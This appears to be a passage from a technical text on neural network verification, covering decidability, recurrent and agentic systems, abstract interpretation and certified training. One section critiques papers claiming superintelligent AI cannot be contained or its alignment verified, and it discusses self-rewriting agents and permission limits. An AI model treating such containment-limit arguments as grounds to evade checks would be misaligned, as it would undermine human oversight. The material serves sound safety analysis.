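$$\sigma(x) = \frac{e^x}{1 + e^x}$$

or its relative tanh instead of ReLU. These functions are curved everywhere, so no activation pattern makes the network linear. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, study networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic unit. They prove that an algorithm for verifying all such networks exactly exists if and only if one exists for all statements about real numbers that involve addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Tarski raised this second question in the 1950s, and it was still open in 2023.

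Allowing a small error avoids the problem. If we ask whether the output can reach 0, and accept "yes" when it comes within some ε of 0, the question is NP-complete for sigmoid networks too, as Isac and colleagues report. On a real computer, even the exact question is decidable, because the network can receive only finitely many inputs. There are 2<sup>6272</sup> possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and an algorithm could in principle run the network on all of them.

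### Comparison with a program that has little memory

Questions about ordinary programs become decidable in the same way if we limit their memory. Suppose a program receives no input and its entire state, including its current position in the code, fits into one kilobyte (8,192 bits). The program then has at most 2<sup>8192</sup> states, or about 10<sup>2466</sup>. If it is still running after that many steps, it has been in some state twice and will repeat itself forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the program stops, and whether it ever crashes, by running it for up to that many steps, but nobody verifies programs this way because it could take far too long.

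The Airbus control software that the Astrée team analysed also uses a fixed amount of memory, so whether it can produce a run-time error was already decidable. But the team still needed the ellipses, octagons and decision trees to make the proof short enough to find.

Decidability does guarantee that a complete method exists. In the theory section, we saw a program that never crashes although the axioms cannot prove it. This cannot happen to a ReLU network for the questions that Sontag's theorem covers, because checking every pattern is itself a proof. The shortest proof therefore needs at most roughly 2<sup>n</sup> linear programs for n units, whereas no formula gives such a limit for programs in general. A complete verifier can fail on a network only by running out of time or memory. But an engineer who has to stop it after an hour gets the same "don't know" that an incomplete checker would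 give.

The one-kilobyte program has these guarantees too, but a ReLU network has a further advantage. If the network can violate its specification, some short input triggers the violation, and one run is enough to check it. The small program might count to 2<sup>8000</sup> before it crashes, so nobody could confirm the error by running it. Deciding whether a program with limited memory ever reaches an error is PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE contains NP and probably much more. The network has this advantage because it has no loops, and a loop-free program that computes with fixed-size numbers has it too. A recurrent network does contain a loop, but Albarghouthi observes that the length of the input determines the number of passes. If the specification covers inputs of every length, however, the number of passes has no limit, and Bollig proves that a basic question about recurrent networks is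 undecidable.

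## Theory of networks that run in a loop, and Rice's theorem as an argument about AI

Questions about a fixed ReLU network are decidable because its computation ends after a known number of steps. Many systems, however, run a network repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. A neural controller's commands change the vehicle position it receives next, and a language model's input includes the text it has just generated. The loop removes the limit on running time and gives the network a memory, since its output can carry information to the next pass. With unlimited memory and time, such a system can compute anything a general-purpose program can, so questions about its behavior become undecidable in general.

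### An unlimited tape in four numbers

*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) proves a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks. Its machines have infinitely many registers, which hold whole numbers and, in groups, vectors of exact fractions. Three instructions add vectors, multiply a vector by a matrix and apply ReLU, which are the usual operations of a network. Other instructions add 1 to a register, subtract 1, jump to another place in the program or halt. No algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the functions that these machines compute, such as robustness, meaning that a small enough change to the input changes the output only slightly.

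The proof hardly uses the network operations. Counting and jumping are enough to run any program, so the theorem would still hold without the three vector instructions. It applies to programs that contain a network for the same reason it applies to other programs, and it leaves open what a network can do in a plain loop.

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had answered that question in the 1990s by showing that a recurrent network can simulate any *Turing machine*. This is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time, and it can run any program. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that a very narrow network is enough. Their loop contains only a fixed ReLU network N with at most four units in each layer, and its only input is its starting state:

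$$x_{k+1} = N(x_k).$$

The state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1. One number can store a whole tape of zeros and ones if we write it in base 4, using the digit 1 for a zero and the digit 3 for a one. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes

$$x = \frac14 + \frac{3}{16} + \frac{3}{64} = \frac{31}{64}.$$

To read the first cell, the network computes

$$\text{lead}(x) = 1 + 8\max(0,\, x - \tfrac12) - 8\max(0,\, x - \tfrac34),$$

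which is 1 if x lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and 3 if x lies between 3/4 and 1. Here it is 1, so the first cell holds a zero. The network removes this cell by computing 4x − lead(x) = 15/16, which stands for the remaining tape 1, 1. To put a digit d at the front, it computes (x + d)/4. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and the output of a ReLU network cannot jump. In the base-4 code, no tape corresponds to a number between 1/2 and 3/4, and the network uses this gap to move gradually from one answer to the other.

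One of the four numbers holds the tape to the left of the machine's reading head. Another holds the rest of the tape and the machine's current state. Moving the head means taking a digit off one of these numbers and putting it on the other. A third number is scratch space.

The fourth number is needed for verification. A verifier has to cover every starting state in a region, such as a box, but most numbers in a box contain the digits 0 or 2 and do not represent a tape. From such a state, the network might reach the target region even though the simulated machine never stops. The fourth number starts at 0, becomes positive as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit, and never decreases. If the target region requires it to be 0, invalid starting states cannot reach the target.

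Deciding whether the loop ever reaches the target is therefore as hard as deciding whether a Turing machine stops, so no algorithm can do it for all such networks. The problem is undecidable even for a single network if the starting state can vary, because Bournez and colleagues' construction can turn a Turing machine that runs any program written on its tape into a fixed network.

### What limits on steps and precision restore

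If we allow at most T passes, we can replace the loop with T copies of the network in a row. This gives an ordinary network without loops, so the question is decidable again. Bournez and colleagues show that its difficulty depends on how we measure a verifier's running time:

| Limit on the number of passes | Can the loop reach the target? |
|---|---|
| T, with running time measured against T itself | NP-complete |
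| T, with running time measured against the number of digits in T | NEXP-complete |
| None | undecidable |

The first two rows differ because even a huge T takes few digits to write down. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long. Complexity theorists have proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, that no NEXP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

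The undecidability result also requires exact arithmetic. Every move of the head multiplies one of the numbers by 4, so a rounding error ε grows to about 4<sup>k</sup>ε after k moves. The usual floating-point format has 53 binary digits of precision, enough for about 26 cells of tape. With four 64-bit numbers, the loop has at most 2<sup>256</sup> states, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, so the question is decidable again, but answering it is as impractical as it was for the one-kilobyte program.

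The construction depends on this multiplication by 4, which moves nearby states farther apart. Some networks that people run in loops have weights that never move two states farther apart. Bournez and colleagues expect verification over many passes to be easier for these networks, but have not proved it. They also leave open how hard the problem is for trained networks.

### Language models with tools

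A language model reads a text and produces a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The surrounding software appends the token to the text and runs the model again. The text serves as memory, but the model can read only a limited amount of it at once, called the *context window*. With 100,000 possible tokens and a window of a million tokens, there are about 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> possible windows. If the model always picks the most probable token and the software drops the oldest text when the window is full, the system must stop or start repeating itself within that many steps, so its behaviour is decidable in principle.

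Some proofs that language models can run any program avoid this limit by letting the window or the precision grow with the length of the input. *Position* (2026) objects that this describes a family of systems, one for each input length, rather than a single system that handles all inputs. Whether a real model with a fixed window can run any program depends on what the software around it does when the window is full.

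If the software lets the model write to files and read them later, the window no longer limits its memory. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, cannot simulate every Turing machine on inputs of unlimited length if they compute with finite precision. An agent can do so if it combines such a transformer with separate modules for executing actions and storing data. This is plausible because the files can serve as the tape, so the model only has to choose the next action from a finite table of rules, which doesn't require unlimited precision.

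Current models make mistakes when they simulate Turing machines by reasoning alone. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, asked four models, including GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to simulate 116 randomly generated machines. Accuracy fell as the number of transitions grew. But an agent that can execute code can run a program instead of simulating it. Suppose a user tells it to run a program M and delete a certain file once M finishes. If the agent reliably follows instructions and has unlimited storage, it deletes the file if and only if M halts, so no algorithm can predict for every M whether the agent will delete the file.

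### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Several papers conclude from examples like this that verified AI is impossible. The best known is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which argues that no algorithm can determine, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. The argument uses a program that first runs an arbitrary Turing machine on a given input, in isolation, and then does something harmful. This program causes harm exactly if the Turing machine halts, so an algorithm that could always determine whether a program will cause harm would solve the halting problem.

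This proof is correct and is a special case of Rice's theorem. It shows that every checker gives a wrong answer, or no answer, for some program. The title makes the much stronger claim that a superintelligent program cannot be contained. Alfonseca and colleagues get from the proof to that claim by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run every program on every input, including programs that harm people.

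*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects to both steps. Engineers want to know what one particular program will do, not what all programs will do, and they routinely predict this. A capable AI may be able to run arbitrary programs, but its designers can build it so that it doesn't. People can also run any program, given enough paper and time, but they choose which procedures to carry out.

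The assumption also helps the argument less than it appears to. If a system ran every program it received, no algorithm could decide for every input whether harm would follow. But it would be easy to decide whether the system is safe on all inputs. It would be unsafe, because somebody could give it a harmful program.

The definition of containment is also a problem, because it requires a control that is both sound and complete, one that blocks the system when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. Computability theory does not rule out a control that is only sound, such as one that blocks every action it cannot prove harmless. This control will block some harmless actions and, depending on the system, perhaps so many that the system becomes useless. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that we must at best accept a small, positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful.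 But the theorem does not imply that a checker must sometimes judge a harmful machine harmless, because the checker can return "don't know".

Alfonseca and colleagues discuss formal verification but dismiss it as limited to highly restricted programs and inputs. They argue that a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. The seL4 kernel is also written in a general-purpose language, C. Its developers avoided some features of C, but the kernel's design made the proof possible, since programs written without those features can still be hard to verify.

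To show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze, Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 five-state Turing machines that nobody had managed to prove run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration completed the proofs for all five-state machines and checked them in Rocq, then called Coq. People were able to determine which five-state machines halt even though no single algorithm can do this for machines of every size.

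*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a similar leap when it argues that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. A universal Turing machine is as expressive as a program can be, but its behavior is easy to predict when its tape contains a program that prints "hello" and stops.

One weak point in CSER's reply is its claim that writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Nobody designed the Collatz program to be difficult, yet mathematicians have been unable for decades to settle how its few short lines behave. The reply also assumes that engineers can make their code transparent. They can do this for code they write, but they don't write a network's weights, which are set by training. CSER does acknowledge that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice.

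### Building systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary AI whether it is aligned. They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They call an AI aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. Alignment in this sense is a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

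Melo and colleagues propose that developers build systems from a few components they have proved to be aligned, combined only by operations that preserve alignment, instead of checking arbitrary systems. This allows infinitely many systems, all aligned by construction. They particularly want every system to be guaranteed to halt. A network without loops always halts, but an agent that calls a network in a loop may not, so they suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

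According to Melo and colleagues, guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too. This is true only if the inputs are also limited in size, as in the paper's main example. Møller and Schwartzbach proved that without such a limit, no algorithm can decide whether a program may crash, even among programs that always halt. If inputs have at most L bits, one can run the system on all of them, but there are about 2<sup>L</sup> inputs to run. For an agent, the counter must also cover its tools. A limit of a thousand tool calls does not make the agent halt if one of the calls starts a program that runs forever.

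Melo and colleagues point out that a network isn't necessarily aligned just because its alignment is decidable, and a decidable check can still take too much computation to run. They therefore add a filter. The judge checks each output the network produces, and if it rejects one, the system returns a prepared harmless output instead. The system then satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the network's weights. CompCert's check on its register assignments works the same way.

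With a filter, the whole problem becomes writing the judge. For a network that should output a probability, the judge only has to check that the number lies between 0 and 1. For a network that writes software or gives medical advice, nobody knows how to write a program that recognises every harmful output. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm caused by several outputs together, each acceptable on its own.

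### Two trilemmas from 2026

*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, general and tractable. Any two of the three are possible together. The argument does not rely on undecidability alone. "Tractable" means that the procedure runs in polynomial time. The formal definition of "general" requires a certificate to cover all inputs and the procedure to certify every aligned system, which makes the procedure complete.

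The trilemma would be false if it did not require completeness. For example, a checker could approve a network only if all weights in the last layer are zero and the resulting constant output is acceptable for every input. This checker would be sound and fast, and its certificates would cover all inputs, but the networks it approved would be useless. Engineers need to know how much better a sound and fast checker can do on the networks they want to use, and the trilemma does not answer that question.

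Agarwal gives three arguments, one for each property that has to fail. The argument against tractability is correct. For ReLU networks, it follows from the NP-completeness of verification, assuming P ≠ NP, and for systems that can run any program, it follows from Rice's theorem. The argument against generality needs two networks that compute the same function, one aligned and the other not. But the trilemma also assumes that alignment depends only on the function a network computes, so its assumptions contradict each other. Much of the supporting evidence is about networks that agree on their training data but differ elsewhere, so they compute different functions.

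The argument against soundness assumes that a fast checker can only try a limited number of inputs, so a network could misbehave on the others. This is a good objection to testing, but it does not apply to abstract interpretation, which covers infinitely many inputs in one calculation.

Bournez and colleagues prove that verification is NP-complete even if all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and no layer has more than four units. Agarwal suggests that restricting the inputs to a bounded region makes sound and fast verification possible, but unless P equals NP, a sound and fast checker still has to miss some true claims under that restriction.

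Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, presents a trilemma that explicitly includes completeness, along with soundness and tractability. Replying to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the safety of any one finite system is decidable, but argues that an AI that rewrites itself could turn into any of infinitely many finite systems. By a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, no algorithm can decide which logical statements are true of all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, and proves that for certain ways of rewriting programs, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite preserves its safety status.

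The paper concludes from this that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This doesn't follow, because the theorem is again about all programs, and an invariant can hold across rewrites just as it holds across passes through a loop. For example, a program could print a digit and then rewrite itself to print the next one, returning to 0 after 9. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but we can prove by induction that it would print only digits. More usefully, a system could accept a rewrite only after a sound checker has verified that the new version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as giving up generality. They do exclude some safe rewrites, but nobody has shown that a capable AI would need those.

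The paper also argues that a supervisor able to verify a general AI must be a general AI, which would then need its own supervisor. Proof checkers are a counterexample because they always halt and can confirm a proof about a program far more complicated than the checker, as long as somebody or something finds the proof.

### Systems whose design nobody chose

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) uses the construction of Alfonseca and colleagues but draws a narrower conclusion, and its title correctly states the limit as one on certifying every safe program. If a program performs a forbidden action on some input, a search through all inputs and running times will eventually find it. But no procedure, however long it runs, can confirm the safety of every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Using an AI as the checker does not remove such limits. *Limitations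 on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a result of this kind for AI systems that verify programs, and extends it from halting to any non-trivial semantic property, including harmful behaviour.

This limit is often tolerable for ordinary software because people can respond when a checker fails. The seL4 team changed its code to make the proof easier, and the Astrée team studied false alarms until it understood which fact the analysis had lost. Both responses depended on someone understanding the design. When a checker returns "don't know" for a trained network, there may be no line of code to rewrite and no designer who knows why the property should hold. Developers can retrain the network, but unless they change how they train it, they have little reason to expect the new weights to be easier to verify.

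Developers still choose the software around the network. If ordinary code limits the number of steps and decides which files an agent may change, people can verify that code with the methods that worked for seL4, and the result holds for any weights. An agent without permission to change a file cannot delete it, whatever instructions it receives. But people can't use this approach to prove that the code the agent writes has no hidden flaw, since that depends on what the network has learned. We can't infer from Rice's theorem how hard such a proof would be for a particular network.

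## Experiments with over-approximation, and with networks trained to be verified

Abstract interpretation carries over to neural networks more directly than annotations or interactive proof, because nobody has to know why the network works. The analysis needs only a transfer function for each kind of instruction, and a ReLU network has two kinds of instruction, weighted sums and ReLU. According to Albarghouthi, the first papers to apply interval analysis to neural networks appeared in 2018.

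For a weighted sum, the analysis adds up the smallest possible values of the terms to get a lower bound, and the largest possible values to get an upper bound. ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so the analysis simply applies it to both bounds. If the inputs of a layer lie within a distance r of a centre c, its sums lie within r′ of c′, where

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

and |W| contains the weights without their signs. Analysing a network this way takes about as much computation as running it twice.

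The weakness of intervals already appears in a network with two ReLU units:

$$y = \max(0,\, x) + \max(0,\, -x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

This is the earlier network for the distance between two numbers, with x in place of their difference. It computes the absolute value of x, so y lies between 0 and 1. Interval analysis finds that each unit lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't track that the two units are never both positive. It therefore concludes only that y lies between 0 and 2, and can't prove that y is at most 1.5.

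Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is 0 and y is again at most 1. But a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each would produce 2<sup>3072</sup> cases. Practical verifiers usually split on the states of units instead, and they need good bounds to keep the number of cases low.

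### Domains that relate units to each other

A *zonotope* describes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the example, x is a single unknown e₁. If the input of a ReLU unit can be positive or negative, the analysis encloses the graph of ReLU in a sloping strip and adds a new unknown for the position within the strip. For an input between l and u, Albarghouthi gives the strip a slope of u/(u − l), which here is ½. The two units become

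$$h_1 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 e_1 + \tfrac14 e_2, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac14 - \tfrac12 e_1 + \tfrac14 e_3.$$

When the analysis adds them, e₁ cancels and leaves y = ½ + ¼e₂ + ¼e₃, which lies between 0 and 1. This is the exact range, even though the description of each unit allows values down to −½, which ReLU can't produce and an interval would exclude.

DeepPoly and CROWN, two methods from 2018 and 2019, instead bound every unit from below and above by linear functions of the network's inputs. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, point out that the two are mathematically identical. For a ReLU unit whose sum v lies between a negative l and a positive u, they use

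$$\lambda v \;\le\; \max(0, v) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l},$$

where λ is typically 0 or 1. In the example, the upper bounds are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their sum is 1, so this method also proves that y is at most 1.

#### Comparison with the analysis of software

A feedforward network has no loops, so the analysis needs no widening and always ends after one pass through the layers. In that respect, a network is easier to analyse than the ten-line programs from the theory section. But it is harder in another respect, because its description contains no hints about which facts to track. The Astrée team could find such hints in the layout of the source text and the idioms of control engineers. A network's units have no names, and in a fully connected layer every unit receives every output of the previous layer.

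In the two-ReLU example, the octagon constraint that the two units sum to at most 1 would be enough. But a layer of 1,000 units has almost 500,000 pairs, and nothing indicates which few might matter. Zonotopes and linear bounds avoid having to choose pairs by relating every unit to the same inputs. They are general-purpose domains, unlike Astrée's ellipses.

The other difficulty is that the error grows from layer to layer. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) measured how much a linear or convolutional layer widens a box of intervals, and found factors between 10 and 100 for most layers. A ReLU layer halves the width on average if the sums are spread evenly around zero. If a network has seven layers that each widen the box tenfold, with ReLU layers in between, an uncertainty of 2/255 (less than 0.01) in each input grows to more than 1,000 in the outputs.

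Interval analysis can fail to verify a network with even one hidden layer. Müller and colleagues give a small network that assigns every input in a square to class 1. Class 2's score is always at least 0.3 lower than class 1's, but interval analysis can only show that it is at most 0.6 higher.

### What over-approximations can and cannot express

Baader and colleagues studied when one can avoid the problem by finding other weights that compute the same function and are easier to analyse. They call an analysis of a network precise if it finds the exact lowest and highest output for every box of inputs.

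Whether interval analysis can be precise depends on the function. If a function of one variable consists of straight pieces and never changes direction, some ReLU network computes it and has a precise interval analysis. An earlier theorem by Mirman and colleagues shows that no such network exists for the absolute value, so the failure in the two-ReLU example isn't due to the choice of weights. Linear bounds can be precise for the absolute value, and for every other function of one variable that consists of straight pieces and whose slope never decreases from left to right.

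With two variables, linear bounds fail too. Consider the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, which a network with one ReLU unit can compute:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2).$$

The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the upper bound on the ReLU unit is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no ReLU network for this function has a precise analysis under any method that encloses each ReLU unit separately in a convex region. (A region is *convex* if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) They consider a small neighbourhood of a point where x₁ = x₂. There, every unit either keeps its state or switches exactly on the line x₁ = x₂, and the analysis can be no more precise than it is for the one-unit network. The result is odd because the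 exact range is easy to find by other means. The function never decreases, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives the range.

An analysis can find tighter bounds if it considers a ReLU unit together with other values in its layer. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that this yields the constraint max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. The table compares the methods on both examples.

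| Method | Absolute value of x, for x from −1 to 1 | Larger of two numbers from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Zonotopes | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly, CROWN) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Several values of a layer together | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| True range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Mao, Zhang and Vechev also prove that this improvement has a limit. In one of their examples, the first part of a network maps a square of inputs to pairs (u₁, u₂) that include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point (1, 1) halfway between them. The second part computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The lowest true output is 1, but any convex region that contains the reachable pairs also contains (1, 1), where the output would be 0. Polyhedra failed on the loop with `y = y + x` for the same reason.

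The theorem covers much more than the example, including analyses that find the smallest convex region for any fixed fraction of the layers at once, short of the whole network. Even these analyses fail on some networks, and their error can be arbitrarily large. The proofs are formalised in Lean. Dividing the inputs into suitable pieces restores exact bounds. So does rewriting the network, but the rewriting in the proof uses the same exact bounds that the analysis was supposed to find.

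These theorems are about exact answers, which a proof rarely needs. Baader and others proved earlier that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds that are correct to within that tolerance. So for practically every task, there are networks that suit even interval analysis, the crudest kind. The theorem doesn't establish whether these networks are small enough to use, or whether training can find them.

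### Interval bounds as a training objective

Developers can't sensibly rewrite millions of weights by hand to make a proof easier, but they can use *certified training*, which trains a network so that a chosen over-approximation can analyse it.

The property is nearly always *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at an image if no change of at most ε to each pixel value alters its classification. Suppose the network gives each class i a score yᵢ and the correct class is t. Ordinary training reduces the loss

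$$L = \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \ne t} e^{\,y_i - y_t}\Bigr),$$

which is small if the correct class has by far the highest score. *Interval bound propagation* (IBP), introduced in 2018, replaces each difference yᵢ − y<sub>t</sub> with the upper bound that interval analysis finds for all permitted changes to the image.

Suppose there are two classes, and the wrong one scores 2 points below the correct one on the original image. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>), about 0.13, so training can't reduce it much further. If interval analysis can only show that the wrong class scores at most 1 point above the correct one, the IBP loss is ln(1 + e), about 1.31. Training then shifts the weights to lower the bound. Once the loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, the bound is negative, which proves that the network is robust at this image.

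The IBP loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss. *Adversarial training* instead searches for a harmful change to each training image and trains the network on the altered image. The search usually uses *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeatedly moves the pixels a little in the direction that increases the loss. The loss on the altered image is never higher than the true worst-case loss, and it is lower if the search misses the most harmful change.

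Oddly, training with bounds tighter than intervals gives worse networks. Jovanović and colleagues, whose work several of the later papers cite, attribute this to the shape of the loss. With tighter bounds, the loss jumps or varies erratically as the weights change, so small steps no longer reliably reduce it.

The best recent methods combine the two approaches. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, first searches for a harmful change and then applies interval analysis only to a small box around it. In a ReLU layer where most units are off, the output box shrinks faster than the input box, so using a small box helps more than its size suggests. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) replaces the adversarial loss in this average with a comparison to a second,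 adversarially trained network. The first network learns to respond to altered images as the second responds to the originals.

The losses in these combined methods are no longer guaranteed upper bounds. The proofs are still valid because a separate sound verifier checks the finished network, just as a sound verifier would check an invariant from a language model.

### Ordinary, adversarial and certified training compared

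Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with different methods and tuned each method systematically. One of their data sets, CIFAR-10, contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals. The following results are for ε = 2/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which a verifier also proves that no permitted change leads to a wrong answer.

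| Training method | Standard accuracy | Correct despite attacks | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27% | not reported | not reported |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

The adversarially trained network withstood a strong set of attacks on 72% of the images, more than any other network in the table. But the verifier, which could split cases and had 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten images, and Mao, Balauca and Vechev stopped there. Ten images is a small sample, but the result was the same for all ten adversarially trained networks in the study, across three data sets and two adversarial training methods. So a network can appear robust on many images even when a verifier cannot prove it robust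 on any of the images it tries.

For the network trained with IBP, the verifier proved robustness for 55.99% of the images and attacks disproved it for 43.90%, so only 0.11% remained undecided.

Part of the explanation is how many ReLU units can switch between on and off when the image changes slightly. A unit that doesn't switch is linear over those changes, so linear bounds describe it exactly and a verifier doesn't need to split on it. Mao, Balauca and Vechev estimated the share of switching units by applying 50 random changes to each image. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, adversarial training greatly reduced this share compared with ordinary training, and certified training reduced it further. At ε = 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the network trained with IBP had about a third as many switching units as one trained with EDAC, a strong adversarial method. Random changes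 can miss some switches, but for the certified networks, interval bounds showed that few other units could switch.

An older experiment, *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), deliberately changed this one factor by adding a term to the loss that rewards units for staying on or off. This made exact verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the gains from more common ways of simplifying a network.

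For small ε, Mao, Balauca and Vechev found that the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds, so making a network as easy as possible to verify with intervals is not the best strategy. These networks rely on a stronger verifier after training. For the original MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10, verification without splitting certified 51.35% of the images, and a complete verifier certified 63.24%. Training therefore doesn't have to make a network verifiable without splitting, as long as it leaves few enough cases to split.

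### The price in accuracy

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that earlier studies compared methods unfairly by reporting only one compromise between standard and certified accuracy for each. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for each method's best compromises. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, their best SABR network reaches 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy. The next table lists the networks with the highest certified accuracy among those they compare with earlier work. Its first column of figures comes from Mao, Balauca and Vechev, who used the same kind of network.

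| Images and permitted change | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 91.27% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 91.27% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), ε = 1/255 | 47.96% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

Training a network to be verified lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The loss is about one percentage point for handwritten digits. For the photographs in CIFAR-10, it is 11 points at the smaller ε and 40 points at the larger one, where the network gets about half of the unaltered images wrong. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results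 were almost always worse.

CompCert's users only have to accept slower code, whereas a network trained for certification gives more wrong answers on ordinary inputs, so a developer has to decide whether the guarantee is worth the extra errors. At ε = 2/255, most of these errors seem to come from making robustness provable rather than from making the network robust. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by less than 3 points and produced a network that withstood more attacks than the one trained for certification.

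It is unclear how much accuracy a network must lose to be verifiable. The approximation theorem suggests that better networks exist, and Baader and colleagues suspect that training with tighter bounds could find some of them if researchers fixed the erratic training loss. But at ε = 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues found only marginal progress since the first IBP networks, and well-tuned plain IBP is still among the best methods. Different methods also fail on the same images. Of 10,000 handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, 452 could not be certified for any of the six networks that Mao, Balauca and Vechev compared. If the networks failed independently, we would expect almost none. Some images may be inherently hard, or the six methods may share a weakness because they all build on interval bounds.

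### Which properties certified training covers

All these figures apply to changes limited separately for each pixel. Mao, Balauca and Vechev know of no certified training method that gives deterministic guarantees for other measures of distance and works on networks of useful size. A slightly rotated or much brighter photograph usually differs from the original by more than ε in many pixels, so the certificate doesn't apply to it. In Mao, Balauca and Vechev's tests on altered digits, certified training helped with many kinds of distortion absent from the training data, but not with changes in brightness.

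A certificate also concerns one image at a time. A certified accuracy of 64.54% means that the verifier succeeded on 6,454 of 10,000 test images. For a new image, someone has to run the verifier again, and without the correct label it can prove only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is right. People would prefer a guarantee for all realistic images, but as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, that set usually has no mathematical definition. Specifications therefore use small regions around known examples instead.

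Networks whose inputs have a clear physical meaning allow more useful specifications. Cordeiro and colleagues cite the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, whose inputs include the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft. One property requires that the network never advise that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers who understood the situation could write this property even though nobody understood the weights. Interval bounds apply to it as they do to robustness, because both properties limit the outputs for a box of inputs.

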